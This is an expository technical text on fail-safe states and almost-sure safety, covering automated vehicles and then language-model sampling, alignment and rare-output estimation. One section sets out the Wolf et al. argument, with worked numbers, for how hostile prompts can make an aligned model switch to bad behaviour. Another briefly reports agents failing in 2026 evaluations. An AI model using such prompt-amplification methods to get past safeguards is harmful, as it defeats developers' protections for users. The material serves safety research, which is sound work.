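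| Average drive before stopping | Failure per trip, q = 0 | Failure per trip, q = 1% | Mean driving time to failure with restarts, q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.34% | 1.3% | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | 2.0% | 3.0% | 33 hours |
| 8 hours | 14% | 15% | 46 hours |
| 24 hours | 33% | 34% | 47 hours |

Frequent stops make each trip safer, but the first failure comes sooner because each stop adds its own risk. Even if stopping carried no risk, the vehicle would average 48 hours of driving before a failure, the same as if it never stopped.

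Temporary stops reduce the long-run risk only if the vehicle makes them when driving is unusually dangerous. In a storm that raises the standard deviation of the noise to 0.25, the vehicle has a 90% chance of leaving its lane within an hour. Pulling over until the storm passes replaces this with the 1% risk of the maneuver. But ordinary driving still carries some risk, so eventual failure remains certain unless the vehicle parks permanently, which ends its use as transport.

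### Rules for ending a trip

In automated driving, the standard term for the fail-safe state is *minimal risk condition*. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) uses the definition then in J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. Under that definition, it is a condition to which a driver or an automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't be completed. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a British definition, adds that the vehicle must be stable and stopped. Both definitions require only that the risk of a crash be reduced, but a truly absorbing state would require zero risk. SAE International's *J3016* (2021) aims to be descriptive rather than normative, so it defines the term but doesn't set rules.

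A car that stops on a wide shoulder with its hazard lights flashing has clearly reached a minimal risk condition, but it's less clear whether a car that stops in a lane full of traffic has. An analysis from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the condition a highly automated car is expected to reach from the one it actually reaches. A car that can't reach the expected condition has failed, but it should still reduce the risk as far as it can.

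UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* sets legal requirements for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car while a person remains available to take over. If the person doesn't respond to a request to take over, the system must perform a *minimal-risk maneuver*. In the original version, the maneuver starts no earlier than ten seconds after the request, unless there is a severe fault. The car then brakes to a standstill in its lane with its hazard lights on, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 meters per second squared. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 kilometers per hour and added provisions on lane changes and minimal-risk maneuvers.

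Braking to a stop at that rate from 130 kilometers per hour takes 9 seconds and 163 meters. Including the ten-second wait, the system has to keep control for about 19 seconds after the first takeover request. At the running example's failure rate, the car would have a 0.01% chance of leaving its lane in that time, even if the original problem didn't make driving any harder.

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists a draft amendment that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table. The new wording is more accurate because a car that stops with a fault may be far from the lowest possible risk.

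### Keeping a verified way to stop

A car can stop safely in an emergency only if it still has room to do so when the emergency begins. Christian Pek, Matthias Althoff and their colleagues developed *fail-safe motion planning* to ensure this. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, add a safety layer to an existing motion planner. While the car drives, the layer repeats three steps:

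1. It computes every position that each other road user could reach over the next few seconds while obeying the traffic rules.
2. It takes the next short piece of the planner's intended path and attaches a fallback path that brings the car to a safe stop.
3. If the combined path avoids all the positions from step 1, the car drives the intended piece. Otherwise it follows the fallback path that it verified in the previous round.

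The car therefore always has a verified way to stop, provided it starts with one. The predictive controllers in the section on bounded disturbances use the same idea when they keep the rest of the old plan as a backup.

For example, suppose two cars drive one behind the other at 20 meters per second, both can brake at 8 meters per second squared, and the rear car repeats the check every half second. If the front car brakes immediately after a check, the rear car may travel another 10 meters before it starts to brake. A gap of 10 meters is then enough, because both cars need the same distance to stop. But if the front car could stop instantly, say by hitting a fallen tree, the rear car would need 35 meters. Whether a gap counts as safe therefore depends on how quickly the designer assumes the front car can stop.

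*Legal safety* guarantees that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. This is sure safety under a bounded disturbance, where the bound comes partly from traffic law. A driver who breaks that law can still hit the car, for example by running a red light or by following too closely when the car makes an emergency stop.

In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff also account for measurement errors and disturbances acting on the car itself. A worst-case check of this kind needs a bound on each of these, and bounds that hold in practice are hard to find.

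Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested the safety layer in critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even when the researchers paired the layer with a planner that ignored other road users. According to a press release from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2020), the layer didn't make the car drive worse in simulations and brought it to a safe stop in emergencies. The test with the unaware planner is good evidence that the layer can catch a planner's mistakes, but weaker evidence about what happens after an unexpected stop, because recorded drivers can't react to the car.

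### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but still hit her. According to a recall document published by NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, the software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The taxi therefore tried to pull over instead of staying where it was, and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 meters). She survived with injuries.

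General Motors hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. Exponent found that the car had failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position (Carrier Management, 2024). Without these errors, it would have made an emergency stop.

Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but here the maneuver itself caused further harm. Designers can't estimate q from routine stops alone, because a car often needs a minimal-risk maneuver when a sensor has failed or it has just crashed, and it is most likely to misjudge its surroundings then. If one in 10,000 routine stops goes wrong but one in 20 stops after a crash does, tests of routine stops underestimate the risk after a crash by a factor of 500.

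### A hundred taxis stopped in traffic

On the evening of March 31, 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their taxi was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, but Semafor's *Major outage hits Chinese robotaxis firm* (2026) cites at least three accidents, and Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles running into the backs of stopped taxis.

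Three accidents among about 100 taxis would be about 3% per stop. The count is too rough for a precise estimate, but it shows that a car stopped in fast traffic isn't in an absorbing state. If other vehicles hit a stopped car at a rate of g per hour, its risk over T hours is about gT. One taxi's screen displayed a message to expect staff within five minutes, but Fortune (2026) reports that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Waiting in traffic for two hours instead of five minutes makes the risk about 24 times as high.

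The waits are long partly because so many cars stop at once. A rescue crew that can quickly reach one broken-down car can't quickly reach a hundred, so a fault that affects a whole fleet also makes each stop more dangerous.

It isn't certain why the taxis stopped where they were. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, attributes it to a lost connection with Baidu's servers, which triggered a rule to minimize risk by stopping in place. If so, the taxis' fail-safe response worked as designed but was poorly suited to a ring road. Baidu had still not published the cause when it resumed part of the service in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

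The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports, citing unnamed sources, that China stopped issuing new permits for such vehicles after the outage. The Chinese commentary also describes a draft national standard that would require a car's onboard system to handle a lost connection without relying on remote staff.

A blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 had caused a similar problem for Waymo. Its cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars handled 7,000 such lights successfully, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Fortune (2025) describes other Waymo cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, where drivers had to swerve around them. The blackout also disrupted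 mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The same event can therefore increase the number of cars that need help and make it harder to help them.

A stopped car may not be able to wait indefinitely, even if nobody hits it. On July 4, 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco's holiday traffic, and some stayed there until their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). Tow trucks had to remove some of the cars.

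### Systems that can't stop

An aircraft in flight can't stop where it is. Its nearest fail-safe state is on the ground, possibly hours away, so engineers have to make it *fail-operational*, meaning it keeps working after a fault.

Suppose each engine of a two-engine aircraft fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, independently of the other, and the aircraft can fly on one engine to an airport three hours away. The first failure happens at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The competing-rates formula, with f = 10⁻⁵ and s = 1/3, gives a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ that the second engine fails before the aircraft lands. The aircraft therefore loses both engines at a rate of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, below the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure condition. If the nearest airport were six hours away, the rate would double and exceed the limit.

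A car also has to be fail-operational, but only until it has stopped. The lane-keeping car at 130 kilometers per hour needs about 19 seconds of working brakes and steering, while the aircraft needs three hours of thrust from its remaining engine. The aircraft's backup also has to survive whatever caused the first failure. Contaminated fuel or volcanic ash can stop both engines at once, and multiplying their separate failure probabilities leaves out that risk.

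## Language models that give every output positive probability

The randomness in a language model comes from its own software, not from outside like the wind that pushes a vehicle. A *language model* is a neural network that extends a text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a sampling program picks the next token at random, favoring high scores. The state is the text so far, and the safe set contains every text that isn't harmful.

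The standard sampling rule gives every text positive probability, so almost-sure safety looks impossible, as it is for a vehicle under Gaussian noise. However, a designer can control the noise in sampling, but not the wind acting on a vehicle.

### Softmax sampling

The standard rule is *softmax*, which makes each token's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. For V tokens with scores z₁ to z_V,

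P(token i) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_V)).

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so no token has probability zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it. This product is also positive, so every text within the length limit can occur, including every harmful one.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 10, 8 and −20. Their probabilities are 88%, 12% and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. In any vocabulary, a token whose score is 30 below the highest has a probability of at most e⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻¹³.

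Designers can also change the *temperature*, a number that divides all the scores before softmax. Halving it doubles every gap between scores, which lowers this limit from 10⁻¹³ to about 10⁻²⁶. At temperature zero, the program always picks the token with the highest score.

Only finitely many prompts fit within a model's length limit. If every one of them can lead to a harmful output, the smallest probability of harm across these prompts is above zero and can serve as δ in the survival bound from the section on unbounded noise. With unlimited use, the model will therefore produce a harmful output with probability one, whatever prompts people send.

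### When a small probability matters

The certainty that a harmful answer will eventually appear may have no practical meaning. Suppose a harmful answer is 51 tokens long and the model receives a billion requests a day. If the first token has a probability of one in a million and each later token has a probability of 90% given the tokens before it, the whole answer has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁹ and would appear about five times a day. If every token had a probability of one in a million, the whole answer would have a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁶ and would take 10²⁹⁷ days on average to appear.

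The probability of a text therefore depends more on how many unlikely steps it contains than on its length. The probabilities of different wordings also add up, so a million equally likely versions of the same harmful answer are together a million times as likely as one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure with probability 10⁻⁹ per answer would almost certainly not appear in such an evaluation, but a model giving a billion answers a day would have a 63% chance of failing at least once each day. If each of those answers has 500 tokens, a token that always scores 30 below the best could appear about once every three weeks.

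### Exact zeros

Several common techniques give some texts a probability of exactly zero.

*Top-k sampling* keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens at each step. *Top-p sampling*, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the three-token example, setting either k = 2 or p = 0.95 excludes the third token. Any text that requires an excluded token at some step has probability zero after that prompt.

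But both methods exclude tokens for being unlikely, not for being harmful. A harmful answer made up of highly ranked tokens remains possible and becomes slightly more likely, because the program rescales the remaining probabilities. A different prompt can also move an excluded token up the ranking. In principle, a designer could check every answer that remains possible after a given prompt, but k = 40 allows about 10¹⁶⁰ texts of 100 tokens.

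*Constrained decoding* blocks every token that would break a formal rule, much as a shield blocks unsafe actions. For example, if the rule requires the answer to be a whole number from 0 to 100, a person can check all 101 possible answers.

Rounding also creates zero probabilities. In 32-bit arithmetic, a token's probability rounds to zero if its score is roughly 100 below the highest score. In 16-bit half precision, a gap of about 17 is enough. Which tokens get rounded to zero depends on their scores and the number format, not on whether they are harmful.

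Rounding can also make a rare token more likely. One common sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one section per token, whose length equals the token's probability. It then draws a random number and picks the token whose section contains it. If the random number has 24 binary digits, its possible values are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Most sections of length 10⁻¹³ fall between these values, so their tokens never appear. A token whose section contains one of these values has a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁸, about 600,000 times what softmax calculated.

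### Banning strings and banning meanings

Constrained decoding can enforce any rule that a program can check exactly, such as a ban on a particular string of letters. Harm usually depends on meaning, which no program can check exactly.

Suppose a model must never reveal the password "tiger". Blocking that string still allows "t-i-g-e-r", the French word *tigre*, and "a large striped cat". A designer can block these too, but there are always more descriptions and codes. These bans also block harmless sentences about zoos.

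Allowing only a short list of answers is stricter but may still not be enough. The words "yes" and "no" are harmless by themselves, but a model limited to them could still cause a death by wrongly answering "yes" when asked whether two medicines are safe together. The closest thing to a fail-safe state is a fixed refusal, which is safe whenever refusing does no harm.

To ban a meaning, a designer needs a way to detect it, such as a second neural network that flags harmful answers. A filter that withholds every flagged answer gives those answers probability zero. But if the network misses 1% of harmful answers, the filter makes failure only 100 times less likely.

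### What training can remove

Developers usually train a model to avoid harmful outputs, a process called *alignment*. A common method rewards good answers and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is λ times the *KL divergence*, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. If r(x) is the reward for text x, the optimal model multiplies the original probability of x by e^(r(x)/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Lowering a text's reward by 20λ divides its probability by about 500 million relative to other texts, but no finite reward can reduce a positive probability to zero.

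*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the original model, and finds that generating several answers and keeping the best one comes close to this limit. The limit concerns average reward, so it doesn't rule out giving harmful answers zero probability. If the original model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, a model that never gives them and otherwise keeps the same relative probabilities has a KL divergence of only −ln(0.99), or about 0.01. Building such a model is hard because it requires identifying all the harmful answers.

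### Prompts that amplify a small probability

A behavior that is very rare after ordinary prompts may be common after others. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can bring out an unwanted behavior, however small the behavior's initial probability.

They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

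P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is badly behaved, P₊ is well behaved, and α is the initial weight of the bad source. The prompt changes the weights. If a prompt is much more probable under P₋ than under P₊, the model continues it mostly as P₋ would. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favor of P₋ after a prompt s are

(α/(1 − α)) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Wolf and colleagues assume that each further sentence drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of the last ratio by more than some β on average. If α is e⁻³⁰ (about 10⁻¹³) and each sentence raises the logarithm by exactly 5, the weight of P₋ is 0.7% after five sentences, 50% after six and 99.3% after seven.

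The theorem scores behavior from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), and assumes that the average score of P₋ is at most some negative number γ after every prompt. A prompt of

(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences is then enough to bring the model's average score below γ + ε. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, this comes to seven sentences for α = e⁻³⁰. Squaring α, to about 10⁻²⁶, raises it only to 13. This is why Wolf and colleagues argue that lowering the probability of a behavior without removing it doesn't protect a model from hostile users.

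Other defenses also lengthen the prompt needed to cause bad behavior, but don't guarantee safety. Generating n answers and choosing the best-behaved adds (ln n)/β sentences, which is 1.4 for n = 1,000 and β = 5. If the developer puts instructions to behave well before every prompt, the length needed grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. Top-p sampling and temperature zero don't help, because the whole distribution converges to the bad source.

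Wolf and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta had already aligned. They couldn't extract an actual bad source from it, so they trained a second copy to behave disagreeably and used its sentences as prompts. From the first few sentences, they estimated that the model's behavior should switch after about three prompt sentences, which roughly matched what they observed. A standard aligning instruction delayed the switch by about one sentence.

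The theorem's assumptions are much stronger than positive probability, because the bad source must keep a fixed share α of the probability for texts of every length. Suppose a model ignored its prompt and made each sentence harmful with probability 10⁻¹³, independently of the others. Every harmful text would have positive probability, but no prompt could make the next sentence more likely to be harmful. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because long runs of harmful sentences become too improbable for any fixed α. Such a model would be useless, though, because it ignores its prompt.

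The proof covers only the next sentence and assumes that every sentence has a true behavior score. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge both points and add that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a well-aligned model. The theorem applies to the model's own outputs, so it doesn't rule out a separate filter that replaces flagged answers with a fixed refusal.

### Guarantees relative to a cost model

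Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) claim in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* that a method called InferenceGuard guarantees almost-sure safety. InferenceGuard leaves the language model unchanged and selects which continuations to keep. It adapts to text the almost-sure cost limit of Sauté RL, described in the section on finite decision processes.

A *cost model*, a network trained to score harmfulness, assigns a cost to each token, and an answer's total cost must not exceed a budget of 10. As in Sauté RL, the theorem relies on an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget. Softmax doesn't prevent a policy from always staying within the budget, because the policy chooses the tokens itself and can give some of them probability zero.

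The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the cost model. If the model assigns a harmful answer a total cost of 9, which is within the budget, the answer counts as safe. The theorem also assumes that a suitable policy exists, which is false if every possible answer to some prompt exceeds the budget.

The working version uses a finite penalty, as Sauté RL does in practice, and searches only some of the possible answers. It generates 128 continuations of 32 tokens at a time and keeps the best quarter. One variant also uses a *critic*, a smaller network that predicts whether a partial answer will end within the budget. If no continuation looks safe, the program tries again, but after a fixed number of rounds it proceeds with the continuations it has, so it can return an answer that exceeds the budget.

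The table shows the share of answers within the budget for two models. Alpaca-7B had no safety training, while Beaver-7B-v3 did.

| Method | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.47% | 75.89% |
| InferenceGuard without critic | 88.14% | 99.7% |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 100% |

These are large improvements, but with Alpaca about 9% of answers still exceeded the budget. Beaver's perfect score doesn't show that its answers stay within the budget with probability one. The test set has 3,400 prompts, and even with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 0.09%.

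The test also couldn't reveal mistakes in the cost model, because Ji and colleagues used it to train the critic, guide the search and grade the answers. They left *jailbreaks*, which are deliberate attempts to break the safeguards, to future work. With the critic, an answer took 71 seconds on Alpaca and 39 on Beaver, compared with about one second for the original models. These figures are from the 2025 version of the paper, which Ji and colleagues published in a journal in 2026.

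### Estimating rare outputs

If a failure can't have probability zero, a developer can try to estimate its probability. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that direct sampling needs about 1/μ runs to observe one event of probability μ, or a billion runs for μ = 10⁻⁹.

*Importance sampling* draws from a distribution q that makes failures more common than under the true distribution p, then corrects for the change by multiplying each observed failure by p/q. In the running example, the program could center the Gaussian on the right-hand marking, so that half of the draws leave the lane. With 1,000 draws, and the result doubled to include the other marking, the estimate of the failure probability has a standard error of about 8%. Direct sampling would need about 300 million steps for the same accuracy.

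Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating the probability that a model's next token would be a particular target. They used small models with one, two and four layers, and ran them at temperature zero, so all the randomness came from the prompts, which they drew from eight artificial distributions. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts per distribution to find the true probabilities, and chose targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

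The importance sampling methods search for prompts that raise the target's score. Another approach, *activation extrapolation*, doesn't need to find a prompt that produces the target. Its main version splits the network's internal values on each run into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair each first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion artificial samples.

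Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by this version of activation extrapolation. A simple Gaussian fit was barely better than guessing the same number every time. But importance sampling fails if the search can't find any prompt that produces the target. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to make it practically impossible to find an input that produces a given output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

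Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate scores zero, one ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. Many raw estimates were exactly zero, where the formula is undefined, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using known probabilities of other targets. A developer facing an unknown risk wouldn't have those probabilities. The experiments also covered only single tokens, which a developer could block. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the worrying behaviors probably involve long texts or actions.

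*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies errors in both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no example of the rarest targets and returns an estimate of zero. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because the network's internal values have heavy tails and can be dependent even when they are uncorrelated.

The paper instead uses *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one run in ten gets from each level to the next, an event nine levels away has a probability of 10⁻⁹. The program can estimate the probability of each step from hundreds of runs instead of billions. But the errors multiply, so if the estimate for every step were 20% too high, the final estimate would be about five times too high.

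Other methods work with whole answers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the prompt fixed and repeatedly proposes edits to the answer, accepting some and rejecting others. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically shift computing time to partial answers that seem more likely to lead to the event, based on the model's internal values. All the text still comes from the original model. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models.

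The ideal guide for such a search would be the probability that a partial answer eventually leads to the event. This function is also the best possible barrier certificate in the section on supermartingales. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out that its value before the first token is the probability the developer wants to estimate, so practical methods have to use an imperfect substitute.

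### Forecasting from a small sample

Jones and colleagues estimate the risk from many queries. For each query, they measure the probability of a harmful answer, even if the model never gives one in the test. This takes little computation because softmax lets a program calculate the probability of a specific text without waiting for the model to produce it.

They then forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. Following extreme value theory, they convert each probability p to a score of −ln(−ln p), fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity, and extend the line. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁹ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. On the extended line, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴ for 10,000 queries and about 2 × 10⁻³ for 100,000.

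Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base versions. They forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error corresponds to a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that assumes a log-normal distribution. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were typically off by a factor of thousands.

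The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they give developers false confidence. The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones and that users don't adapt to the model's answers. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million, while these tests extrapolated by a factor of at most 900.

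### Failures far above the sampling tail

An *agent* is a language model that can take actions, such as running programs. In 2026 evaluations, including some by the UK AI Security Institute, deployed and unreleased agents failed far more often than the tiny probabilities softmax gives to unlikely tokens could explain. A token with a probability of 10⁻¹³ at each step appears in about one in a billion runs of 10,000 tokens. An agent that fails in 1% of runs fails ten million times as often.

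Failures this common can come from tokens that the model ranks highly, so removing low-probability tokens may barely reduce the failure rate. Some failures could occur even at temperature zero, where there is no sampling noise. A developer has to change what the agent usually does in those situations or limit the actions it can take.
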